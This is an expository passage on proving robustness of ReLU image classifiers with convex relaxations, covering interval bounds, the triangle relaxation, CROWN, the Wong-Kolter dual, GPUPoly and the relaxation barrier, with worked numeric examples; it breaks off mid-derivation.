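# Convex relaxation verification of ReLU networks: what a certificate means and how the certified fraction changes with the perturbation budget

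## ReLU classifiers, perturbation budgets and robustness

Neural network verification proves mathematically how a trained network behaves on a whole region of inputs, whereas testing checks single inputs. For image classifiers, researchers most often verify robustness, which means that the predicted class stays the same even if every pixel changes by a small amount. Convex relaxation is one of the main ways to prove this for networks whose nonlinear parts are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, x). A verifier of this kind takes a network, an input and a perturbation budget ε, the largest change to consider. It either proves that the prediction stays the same for every change within the budget or gives no answer. The certified fraction is the share of test inputs for which the verifier finds a proof, and it falls as the budget grows.

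Interest in such proofs grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that still switch a network's prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the decade after adversarial examples were discovered, researchers repeatedly proposed defenses that stopped the known attacks but were then weakened by stronger or better-tuned ones. According to *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018), attacks broke many of the defenses in papers at one leading machine learning conference before the review period was over. A proof does not have this weakness, because it also covers the changes that no attack has tried.

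### The network and its prediction

A feedforward ReLU network passes its input through a sequence of layers. In the notation of Wong and Kolter, the input is $z_1 = x$, and each layer computes

$$\hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i, \qquad z_{i+1} = \max(\hat z_{i+1}, 0).$$

Hidden layer $i$ multiplies the previous layer's values by a weight matrix $W_i$, adds a bias vector $b_i$, and applies the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The value $\hat z$ that enters a ReLU is called its pre-activation. The last layer has no ReLU. Its outputs $f(x)$ are the logits, one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. This description also covers convolutional layers, since a convolution is multiplication by a matrix in which many weights are zero and others repeat.

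Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, three ReLUs and one output:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2).$$

This network becomes a classifier if its inputs are the brightness of two pixels, each between 0 and 1, its output is the logit of a class "bright", and the logit of a second class "dark" is fixed at 0.5. The image (0.8, 0.3) then has logits 0.8 for "bright" and 0.5 for "dark", so the network predicts "bright".

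### The budget and the margin

To say that a change is small, one needs a measure of size. Most of this literature uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The inputs within ε of x form a box, the ℓ∞ ball:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i\}.$$

Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to lie between 0 and 1. With ε = 2/255, a pixel with the stored value 100 can take any value from 98 to 102. With ε = 0.1, it can change by about 25 levels in either direction. All pixels can change at once and independently, so even a small budget allows a very large number of different images. Verifiers often also require the changed pixels to stay between 0 and 1.

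Three image datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. GTSRB is a German collection of traffic sign photographs. *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (Franco, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) uses its first ten classes, with 4,800 test images.

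Let c be the class that the network predicts for x. The margin at a nearby input x′ is the logit of c minus the highest other logit:

$$m(x') = f_c(x') - \max_{j \ne c} f_j(x').$$

While the margin is positive, the prediction is still c. The network is therefore robust at ε if the smallest margin anywhere in the ball is positive:

$$\min_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} m(x') > 0.$$

In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.1, the first pixel can fall no lower than 0.7, so the "bright" logit is at least 0.7. The smallest margin is 0.2, which is positive, so the input is robust at 0.1. At ε = 0.3, the first pixel can fall to 0.5, where the two logits tie.

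Papers differ on which class c should be. Franco and colleagues use the predicted class, as do Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Under this definition, a misclassified input counts as robust if the network predicts the same wrong class throughout the ball. Others use the true label, so a misclassified input can never count as robust.

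### The robust radius and why it is hard to compute

The robust radius of an input is its distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes. In the two-pixel example it is 0.3. It is often called the "minimum adversarial distortion", and Bosman, Berger and colleagues call it the critical ε in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. Anyone who can decide whether an input is robust at a given budget can find the radius by bisection. A search between 0 and 0.4 first checks whether the input is robust at 0.2, then checks 0.3 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. Eight checks narrow the range to less than 0.002.

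Checking robustness at even a single input is difficult. A ReLU is active when its pre-activation is positive, passing the value on unchanged, and otherwise inactive, outputting zero. If every ReLU kept one state throughout the ball, the network would be a linear function there, and standard linear programming would find the smallest margin quickly. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The aircraft collision avoidance networks in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) had only 300 ReLUs each, yet 2³⁰⁰ cases are far too many for any computer to check one by one.

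No general shortcut exists unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Katz and colleagues proved this by encoding a classic hard problem, 3-SAT, in a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three variables or negated variables, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes at least one entry in every clause true. Bollig gives a compact version of the proof. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a negated variable becomes 1 minus that input. For a clause with entries $r_1, r_2, r_3$ the network computes

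$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - r_1 - r_2 - r_3),$$

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. The sum over k clauses equals k exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula. Inputs are real numbers, so something must rule out values such as 0.4. A few more neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(r - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - r) - 0.5$ for each input, which is zero only at r = 0 and r = 1. A fast method for deciding whether a ReLU network can produce given outputs would therefore also be a fast method for 3-SAT, and with it for every problem in the class NP.

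Later work extended this hardness result to other cases. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that deciding several kinds of ℓ∞ robustness is co-NP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for problems where a "no" answer has a short proof, here a counterexample. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is still hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. Approximation can be hard too. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the radius for n neurons under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) gives an argument that the hardness is not limited to specially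 constructed networks that would become easy to verify with a little noise in the weights.

Computing the exact radius is at least as hard as deciding whether the classifier is robust at a given ε, because comparing the radius with ε answers that question. These hardness results describe the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify.

### Attacks and verifiers

An attack searches the ball for a counterexample, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD calculates how the network's loss responds to each pixel, moves all pixels a small step in the direction that most increases the loss, brings any pixel that has left the ball back to the edge, and repeats. If PGD reaches a point with a different prediction, the input is not robust, and the distance to that point is an upper bound on the robust radius.

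When an attack fails to find an adversarial example, one may still exist. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how often PGD misses adversarial examples by comparing its results with exact ones on MNIST. For one network at ε = 0.1, 4.11% of test images were misclassified or successfully attacked by PGD, while 4.38% were misclassified or had an adversarial example within the budget. For a network with the same architecture, trained and tested at ε = 0.4, the figures were 39.22% and 48.98%, so PGD missed adversarial examples for nearly one test image in ten. PGD was far more likely to miss them when the image's robust radius was close to the budget.

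A complete verifier gets the exact answer, given enough time. The method of Tjeng and colleagues is mixed-integer programming, which optimizes over linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The ball and the weights are linear already, so only the ReLUs need work. For each ReLU the verifier first proves a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the pre-activation $\hat z$ over the ball. If both lie on the same side of zero, the ReLU has a fixed state and its output z is linear. If l < 0 < u the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier adds a variable a that can only be 0 or 1:

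$$z \ge 0, \quad z \ge \hat z, \quad z \le u\,a, \quad z \le \hat z - l(1 - a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Setting a = 0 forces z = 0, the inactive state, and setting a = 1 forces $z = \hat z$, the active state. The solver searches the ball for a point where some other logit exceeds that of c. It either finds such a point, which is a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

Branch and bound, the other common approach, starts with a quickly computed lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If the bound is positive, the input is robust. If not, the verifier splits the problem, for example into one case where a chosen ReLU is active and one where it is inactive, and bounds each part separately. It drops the parts with a positive bound and splits the rest again. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses this method and, according to Bosman and colleagues, won the annual verification competition in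 2021, 2022 and 2023.

An incomplete verifier based on relaxation in effect stops after the easily computed bound. It replaces the set of logits that the ball can produce with a larger convex set, over which the smallest margin is easy to compute or bound. If the margin is positive everywhere in the larger set, it is also positive everywhere in the true set, which the larger set contains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that "soundness comes from containment". If the margin is negative somewhere in the larger set, the result is inconclusive, because no real input may be able to produce that point. The largest budget at which such a verifier succeeds is the certified radius, which can be smaller than the robust radius but never larger.

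A sound verifier never certifies an input that is not robust. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that certifies nothing is sound. A complete verifier decides every case if given enough time. Rounding errors aside, mixed-integer programming is both sound and complete, while a relaxation is only sound. The distinction is less clear in practice because solvers run under time limits. Tjeng and colleagues stopped theirs after 1,200 seconds per image, and a complete verifier that runs out of time leaves the input undecided, as a relaxation can.

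### Three ways of training

Plain training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the unmodified training images. Adversarial training runs an attack, usually PGD, on each training image and lowers the loss on the attacked version; Franco and colleagues did this with ε = 0.01 and up to 40 steps. Certified training uses a relaxation to compute an upper bound on the loss over the entire ball, then lowers that bound. An adversarially trained network may well be robust, but this has to be proved separately. Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial training gives no guarantee, because the attack only approximates the worst case.

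How hard a network is to verify depends heavily on how it was trained. Tjeng and colleagues compared two convolutional MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs, at ε = 0.1. After certified training, an average of 121 ReLUs per image were unstable and verification took 3.5 seconds, compared with 546 unstable ReLUs and 136 seconds after adversarial training.

### Certified, attacked or undecided

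Running an attack and a verifier on the same input gives one of three outcomes. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) marks a correctly classified image as robust if the lower bound on the margin is positive against every other class, not robust if PGD finds a counterexample, and unknown otherwise. The results of Tjeng and colleagues fall into the same three categories, but their solver supplied counterexamples as well as proofs. They measured the margin from the true label, so all their certified images are correctly classified.

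| Network and training | ε | Certified | Misclassified or attacked | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 95.62% | 4.38% | 0% |
| MNIST, convolutional, adversarial training | 0.1 | 92.79% | 4.21% | 3.00% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, certified training with a semidefinite relaxation | 0.1 | 69.19% | 14.36% | 16.45% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, certified training | 2/255 | 49.80% | 49.84% | 0.36% |
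| CIFAR-10, residual, certified training | 8/255 | 22.40% | 77.29% | 0.31% |

For the adversarially trained network in the second row, the true share of images that are both correctly classified and robust is between 92.79% and 95.79%. The width of that range depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as the network. In the third row, a different verifier certified 372 of the images on which the mixed-integer solver ran out of time.

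With an incomplete verifier alone, the certified share is only a lower bound on the robust share, and the size of the gap is unknown. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls the robust inputs that a relaxation fails to certify "false negatives" and notes that they cannot be identified in practice. (Wong and Kolter use the same term for the opposite error, an adversarial input that goes undetected, which a sound verifier never makes.) Complete verification would remove this uncertainty, but Bosman and colleagues found it too computationally demanding to give dependable radii for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and those networks are tiny by current standards.

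## How a convex relaxation produces a certificate

A verifier based on convex relaxation works with a relaxed network, which can produce every output of the real one and some extra ones. The computation has four steps:

1. Prove the limits l and u on every pre-activation, called the pre-activation bounds.
2. Keep every stable ReLU, one whose bounds lie on one side of zero, and replace every unstable ReLU with a convex region that contains its graph between l and u.
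3. For each class other than the predicted one, find the smallest margin against that class in the relaxed network, or a number that is provably no larger.
4. Certify the input at ε if all these numbers are positive.

The proof of soundness takes two lines. The set R of neuron values that the relaxed network allows contains the set S that inputs in the ball can produce, and a minimum over a larger set is no higher:

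$$\min_{R} m \;\le\; \min_{S} m.$$

If the left side is positive, so is the right side, and the input is robust.

This argument needs valid pre-activation bounds, because the convex region covers the ReLU's graph only between l and u. A verifier gets them one layer at a time. In the first layer they are exact: if a neuron has weights w and bias b, its pre-activation ranges over

$$w \cdot x + b \;\pm\; \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1,$$

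where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, since each pixel can move by ε in whichever direction its weight favors. Once the bounds for the first few layers are valid, the relaxed version of those layers contains all the true values, so the smallest and largest values of the next pre-activation over it are valid bounds too. As Salman and colleagues point out, a practical network may need millions of these small optimization problems. The methods below differ mainly in how cheaply they solve them and how much precision they give up.

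A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to compare them. Its margin is

$$m(x) = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.4),$$

and the input to verify is x = 0. The margin is 1 for negative x. It falls to 0.2 at x = 0.4, then falls more slowly because the second ReLU has become active, and reaches zero at x = 0.8. The robust radius is therefore 0.8. The pre-activation bounds are −ε and ε for the first ReLU, and −0.4 − ε and −0.4 + ε for the second, which stays inactive for every budget up to 0.4.

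### Interval bounds

The cheapest method tracks only a range for each neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each range as a center μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The new bounds are l = μ′ − r′ and u = μ′ + r′. The ReLU never decreases, so its output lies between max(l, 0) and max(u, 0), and the next layer starts from that range. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

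Bounding each logit separately in the last layer can make the bound on the margin too loose. Suppose one hidden neuron h lies between 0 and 1, and the two logits are h + 0.5 and h. Their separate ranges are 0.5 to 1.5 and 0 to 1, which would allow a margin as low as −0.5, although the margin is always 0.5. Gowal and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting one logit's row of weights from the other's and then bounding the difference directly.

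In the two-ReLU example, the first ReLU outputs at most ε and the second at least 0. Combining these extremes gives a lower bound of 1 − 2ε on the margin, so interval bounds certify every budget below 0.5. For budgets between 0.4 and 0.8, the two extremes never occur together, because the first ReLU outputs ε only at x = ε, where the second outputs more than 0.

A second example isolates this weakness:

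$$m(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = 1 - |x|.$$

Its robust radius around x = 0 is 1. Each ReLU can output anything from 0 to ε, so the interval bound is again 1 − 2ε and the certified radius is 0.5. One ReLU reaches ε at x = ε and the other at x = −ε. Interval bounds ignore that the two neurons share an input, so they count both maxima at once.

This loss grows with depth. Wong and Kolter measured it on a network with random weights, two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons, at ε = 0.05. The first output actually varied between 1.81 and 1.85, and their convex relaxation gave nearly the same range. A simple layer-by-layer interval bound gave −11.68 to 13.47, about 600 times as wide as the true range. However, Gowal and colleagues found that training networks to have good interval bounds changed the weights so that the bounds became much tighter.

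### The triangle relaxation

A better relaxation keeps track of how each ReLU's output depends on its input. For an unstable ReLU with l < 0 < u, the triangle relaxation allows every pair (ẑ, z) that satisfies

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat z - l)}{u - l}.$$

The first two inequalities bound the ReLU's graph from below, and the third bounds it from above with the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together they define a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. The relaxation is loosest at ẑ = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows values up to −ul/(u − l), or 0.5 when l = −1 and u = 1.

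The mixed-integer encoding used for complete verification gives the same triangle if its variable a can take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints z ≤ ua and z ≤ ẑ − l(1 − a) are then easiest to satisfy at a = z/u, and substituting this value gives the third inequality above.

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) uses the triangle inside a complete verifier called Planet. According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Planet starts from interval bounds, builds a linear program from the triangles, and solves it for the smallest and largest value of each neuron to tighten the bounds. Tighter bounds give smaller triangles, which can tighten the bounds again, so Ehlers repeated the process until the total change fell below 1.0, with a cap on the number of updates.

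Once every unstable ReLU has its triangle, the constraints from the ball, the layers, the stable ReLUs and the triangles are all linear. Minimizing the margin is then a linear program, and a ten-class classifier needs nine such programs for each input, one for each rival class.

In the first example, take a budget between 0.4 and 0.8, so that both ReLUs are unstable. The margin contains −2 times the first output, so the worst case puts that output on the upper line of its triangle, (x + ε)/2. It contains +1.5 times the second output, so the worst case puts that one as low as possible, at max(0, x − 0.4). The relaxed margin is

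$$1 - (x + \varepsilon) + 1.5\max(0,\, x - 0.4).$$

It falls until x = 0.4 and rises afterwards, so its minimum is 0.6 − ε. The triangle relaxation therefore certifies every budget below 0.6.

At ε = 0.7 the input is robust, because the smallest true margin in the ball is 0.05, at x = 0.7. The minimum margin in the relaxation is −0.1, so the verifier can't certify the input. The relaxed network reaches −0.1 at x = 0.4 by letting the first ReLU output 0.55. The real ReLU outputs 0.4 there, and the real margin is 0.2. Branch and bound would certify the input with a single split, into x ≥ 0 and x < 0.

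In the second example, the upper lines are (x + ε)/2 and (ε − x)/2. Their sum is ε for every x, so the lower bound on the margin is 1 − ε and the certified radius is 1, the exact value. The triangle relaxation succeeds here because it bounds both outputs in terms of the same x, so the two x terms cancel.

### Linear bounds

Linear programs take a long time on large networks, especially if the verifier solves two for every neuron to get its pre-activation bounds. Faster methods keep just one line below each unstable ReLU and one line above it:

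$$\alpha \hat z \;\le\; z \;\le\; \frac{u(\hat z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line is the top of the triangle. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. Any α from 0 to 1 is valid because the line then lies at or below ẑ when ẑ is positive, and at or below zero when ẑ is negative.

With one line on each side, the verifier needs no linear programming solver. It starts from the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Where a weight is positive, a small output makes the margin small, so the verifier substitutes the lower line. Where a weight is negative, it substitutes the upper line. The result is a linear function of that layer's pre-activations, and therefore of the outputs one layer earlier. Repeating this step back to the input, a procedure called back-substitution, gives weights w and a constant b such that

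$$m(x') \;\ge\; w \cdot x' + b \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ in the ball.}$$

The minimum of the right side over the ball is

$$w \cdot x + b - \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1.$$

If this number is positive for every rival class, the verifier certifies the input. It computes pre-activation bounds the same way, but starts from a hidden neuron instead of the margin.

The formula also gives the point where the linear bound is lowest. At that point, each pixel is at the bottom of its range if its weight in w is positive and at the top if its weight is negative. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) runs the real network on this point when a proof fails. If the real margin there is zero or less, the point is a true counterexample. If the margin is positive, the failure comes from the relaxation, and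 the method uses the point to choose which neuron to split next.

Methods of this type differ in how they choose the lower slope. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* introduced Fast-Lin, which gives both lines the slope u/(u − l), so that the region between them is a parallelogram. DeepZ, from *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), also uses parallel lines. Parallel lines are simpler to work with because the upper and lower bounds on an output have the same weights w and differ only in the constant. On larger networks, Fast-Lin's certified radii were usually within about 10% of those from methods based on linear programming, and always within 35%, and it ran 33 to 14,000 times faster.

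CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, lets the lower slope differ from the upper one. It sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. The reason is geometric. The area between the ReLU and its lower line is

$$\frac{\alpha\, l^2 + (1 - \alpha)\, u^2}{2},$$

which is smallest at α = 1 when u is larger than |l|, and at α = 0 when it is smaller. DeepPoly, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, reaches the same precision as CROWN.

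The relaxation with the smallest area does not always give the best bound on the margin, because the area does not depend on how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output. Newer verifiers therefore treat α as a variable. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses a gradient-based procedure to adjust the bounds and raise the lower bound on the margin step by step. Every α between 0 and 1 is valid, so the procedure can stop at any time and still give a sound result. In 2026, Li and colleagues present this optimizable slope as part of the standard setup.

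The first example shows how much the choice matters. Only the second ReLU's lower slope has an effect, because the first ReLU has a negative weight and uses its upper line. For a budget between 0.4 and 0.8, back-substitution gives

$$m(x) \;\ge\; 1 - \varepsilon - 0.6\alpha + (1.5\alpha - 1)\,x,$$

and the minimum over the ball is

$$1 - \varepsilon - 0.6\alpha - \varepsilon\,|1.5\alpha - 1|.$$

At α = 2/3 the terms in x cancel and the bound becomes 0.6 − ε, the same as for the triangle relaxation. The table compares this choice with the others. The lower bounds apply to budgets between 0.4 and 0.8.

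| Method | Lower slope of the second ReLU | Lower bound on the margin | Certifies budgets below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | none | 1 − 2ε | 0.5 |
| CROWN's area rule | 0 | 1 − 2ε | 0.5 |
| Parallel lines | (ε − 0.4)/(2ε) | 1 − 2ε + 0.75(ε − 0.4)²/ε | about 0.509 |
| Optimized slope | 2/3 | 0.6 − ε | 0.6 |
| Triangle relaxation | both lower edges | 0.6 − ε | 0.6 |
| Exact minimum | no relaxation | 0.4 − 0.5ε | 0.8 |

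CROWN's rule does slightly worse than parallel lines here, although it did better on average in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A slope of 1 would do even worse, certifying no budget above 0.4. In the second example, 1 − |x|, both weights are negative, so the bound doesn't use the lower lines, and every linear method in the table certifies up to the exact radius of 1.

### The dual of Wong and Kolter

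Wong and Kolter instead use linear programming duality to get the same kind of bound. Every linear minimization problem has a dual, which is a maximization problem. The dual's value at any feasible point, meaning any point that satisfies its constraints, is no higher than the minimum of the original problem. A verifier can therefore pick a feasible point by a simple rule and compute the dual's value there. If that value is positive, the margin is positive throughout the relaxed network, even if another feasible point would give a higher value.

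Wong and Kolter show that, for the triangle relaxation, a single backward pass through a slightly modified network produces a feasible point. Let q be the vector with 1 for the predicted class, −1 for the rival class and 0 elsewhere, so that the margin is q multiplied by the logits. With k for the output layer, the pass starts from $\nu_k = -q$ and goes back one layer at a time:

$$\hat\nu_i = W_i^{\top} \nu_{i+1}.$$

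At each ReLU j of layer i it then computes

$$\nu_{i,j} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the ReLU is always inactive,} \\ \hat\nu_{i,j} & \text{if it is always active,} \\ \dfrac{u_{i,j}}{u_{i,j} - l_{i,j}}\,[\hat\nu_{i,j}]_+ - \alpha_{i,j}\,[\hat\nu_{i,j}]_- & \text{if it is unstable.} \end{cases}$$

Here $[v]_+$ is max(v, 0) and $[v]_-$ is max(−v, 0). The first two cases are the same as in backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients: an inactive ReLU blocks the signal and an active one passes it on. Only the unstable ReLUs are different, and each has a free number α between 0 and 1. The lower bound on the margin is

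$$J = -\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \nu_{i+1}^{\top} b_i \;-\; x^{\top}\hat\nu_1 \;-\; \varepsilon\lVert\hat\nu_1\rVert_1 \;+\; \sum_{i=2}^{k-1}\;\sum_{j\ \text{unstable}} l_{i,j}\,[\nu_{i,j}]_+.$$

The first sum collects the biases, and the second term comes from the unperturbed input. The third term accounts for the perturbation budget. $\hat\nu_1$ has one entry per pixel, and moving every pixel by ε in the worst direction lowers the bound by ε times the sum of the entries' absolute values. The last sum comes from relaxing the unstable ReLUs, and it is never positive because l is negative for all of them. For another ℓp norm, only the norm in the third term changes.

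Applied to the two-ReLU example at a budget between 0.4 and 0.8, the pass starts from −1. Multiplying by the output weights −2 and 1.5 gives 2 for the first ReLU and −1.5 for the second. The first ReLU has bounds −ε and ε, so u/(u − l) is one half and its value becomes 1. The second becomes −1.5α. Both ReLUs receive x with weight 1, so $\hat\nu_1$ = 1 − 1.5α. The biases contribute 1 − 0.6α, the budget term is −ε|1 − 1.5α|, and the relaxation of the first ReLU costs ε. The total is

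$$J = 1 - 0.6\alpha - \varepsilon\,|1 - 1.5\alpha| - \varepsilon,$$

which is exactly the bound that back-substitution gave.

The dual is thus the same calculation in different notation. The weights w of the linear bound are $-\hat\nu_1$, and each α in the dual is the slope of a lower line. Wong and Kolter set every α to u/(u − l), which reproduces Fast-Lin's parallel lines and certifies the example up to about 0.509. The optimized slope matched the triangle because, for fixed pre-activation bounds, the best value of the dual equals the minimum of the linear program. Salman and colleagues prove this equality for a wider class of relaxations, including those for other activation functions.

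### Back-substitution on a large network

Back-substitution takes much more computation as networks grow, mostly because of the pre-activation bounds. For a network with n layers of N neurons each, passing the bounds of one layer back through one earlier layer takes on the order of N³ operations. Each layer needs its own pass through all earlier layers, so the total is on the order of n²N³.

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) presents GPUPoly, which runs DeepPoly's computation on graphics processors. Each neuron has linear lower and upper bounds in terms of earlier neurons, and numerical lower and upper bounds l and u. To improve u, GPUPoly substitutes the linear bounds of one layer after another. After each substitution it inserts the known numerical ranges to get a candidate for u, and it keeps the smallest one. The neurons of a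 layer don't depend on one another, so GPUPoly puts their coefficients in the rows of one matrix and does each step for all of them by matrix multiplication.

GPUPoly reduces computation in two further ways without changing the result. First, each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small window of the layer before, so GPUPoly stores and multiplies only the coefficients inside these windows. With 3-by-3 filters in one layer and 2-by-2 filters in the layer before it, a neuron depends on a 3-by-3 window one layer back and a 4-by-4 window two layers back. Second, GPUPoly drops a neuron from the matrix as soon as a candidate bound shows that its ReLU is stable, because the relaxation is then exact and a tighter bound would not help.

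GPUPoly is at least 190 times faster than the earlier parallel CPU version of DeepPoly. On a convolutional MNIST network with 88,000 neurons, the median time per image fell from 271 seconds to 0.27 seconds. GPUPoly could also prove robustness for a 34-layer residual network with nearly a million neurons in about 35 milliseconds.

Müller and colleagues also compared GPUPoly with CROWN-IBP, a less computationally demanding method that computes pre-activation bounds with intervals and uses linear bounds only for the final margin. On a normally trained six-layer MNIST network at ε = 8/255, GPUPoly certified 7,291 of the 9,844 correctly classified images and CROWN-IBP certified none. On a network trained with CROWN-IBP and tested at ε = 0.3, GPUPoly certified 9,338 of 9,820 images and CROWN-IBP certified 9,332. Better pre-activation bounds therefore accounted for all the certificates on the normally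 trained network but made almost no difference on the other.

### Rounding

The soundness proof treats all numbers as exact, but computers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, distinguishes rounding in the verifier's calculations from rounding in the network it verifies. GPUPoly accounts for both. It stores each coefficient as a small interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. It also widens every product by one step of the number format to cover rounding in the network. According to Müller and colleagues, this doubles the memory needed and more than doubles the number of operations.

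Murray tested how these precautions affect the number of images certified for five image classifiers. In 64-bit arithmetic, GPUPoly certified exactly the same images with and without an allowance for the network's rounding. The classifiers run in 32-bit arithmetic, however, and in GPUPoly's 32-bit mode certified accuracy fell from 97.09% to 90.46% on MNIST, from 49.43% to 0.02% on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images in the same format as MNIST), and from 41.26% to 0.02% on CIFAR-10. The main cause was the verifier's own outward rounding, because the small allowances accumulate through every step of back-substitution. Many other verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, assume exact arithmetic throughout.

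### From one budget to a certified radius

Each run of these methods checks one budget. Finding the certified radius requires a search because the bound depends on ε both directly, through the budget term, and indirectly, through l and u, which determine the lines and which ReLUs are unstable. Zhang and colleagues use bisection and recompute all pre-activation bounds at every budget they try. Wong and Kolter use Newton's method, which took five or six steps per image on MNIST.

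Zhang and colleagues compared the average certified radii of CROWN and Fast-Lin on 100 test images, leaving out misclassified ones and picking one rival class at random for each image. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average was 0.00823 with Fast-Lin and 0.00997 with CROWN. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven such layers, CROWN increased the average by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, but took 17 seconds per image instead of 9. One brightness level is about 0.0039, so even the larger CIFAR-10 radius is less than half a level.

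## How much a relaxation loses and what tighter methods recover

Certified radii may be this small because the network changes its prediction after a tiny perturbation, or because the relaxation is too loose to prove that it doesn't. An attack can help tell the two apart, and on small networks an exact solver can often determine which explanation is correct.

### Sources of looseness

Salman and colleagues list three ways in which a relaxation loses precision. It treats the ReLUs of a layer one at a time, each over its own range, and so partly ignores which values can occur together. It computes bounds recursively, so a loose bound in an early layer makes the triangles larger in every later layer. Finally, every unstable ReLU adds loss because its triangle contains points that are not on the ReLU's graph.

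A single ReLU can be enough to spoil a bound. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The difference $x_1 - x_2$ ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle allows outputs up to $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ the ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle allows 0.5, so the upper bound on the maximum becomes 1.5 instead of 1. The difference can't be positive when $x_2 = 1$, but the triangle doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the difference.

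Computing the same function with a different ReLU network does not always make the relaxation exact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that no finite ReLU network for the maximum of two inputs gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation. Networks with exact bounds do exist for convex and for monotone piecewise linear functions of a single input.

### The convex relaxation barrier

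For given pre-activation bounds, no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can do better than the linear program built from triangles, because the triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph. Salman and colleagues prove that the dual of the original problem, with exact ReLUs, gives no better bound, since it has the same optimum as the dual of the relaxed problem.

For a ReLU network, the reason is fairly simple. The dual does not enforce the equation z = ReLU(ẑ). It adds λ(z − ReLU(ẑ)) to the objective for each neuron, where λ is a number that the verifier may choose, and it treats the equations of the linear layers the same way with numbers μ. Once these numbers are fixed, each ReLU contributes a separate minimization:

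$$\min_{l \le \hat z \le u} \; \mu \hat z - \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z).$$

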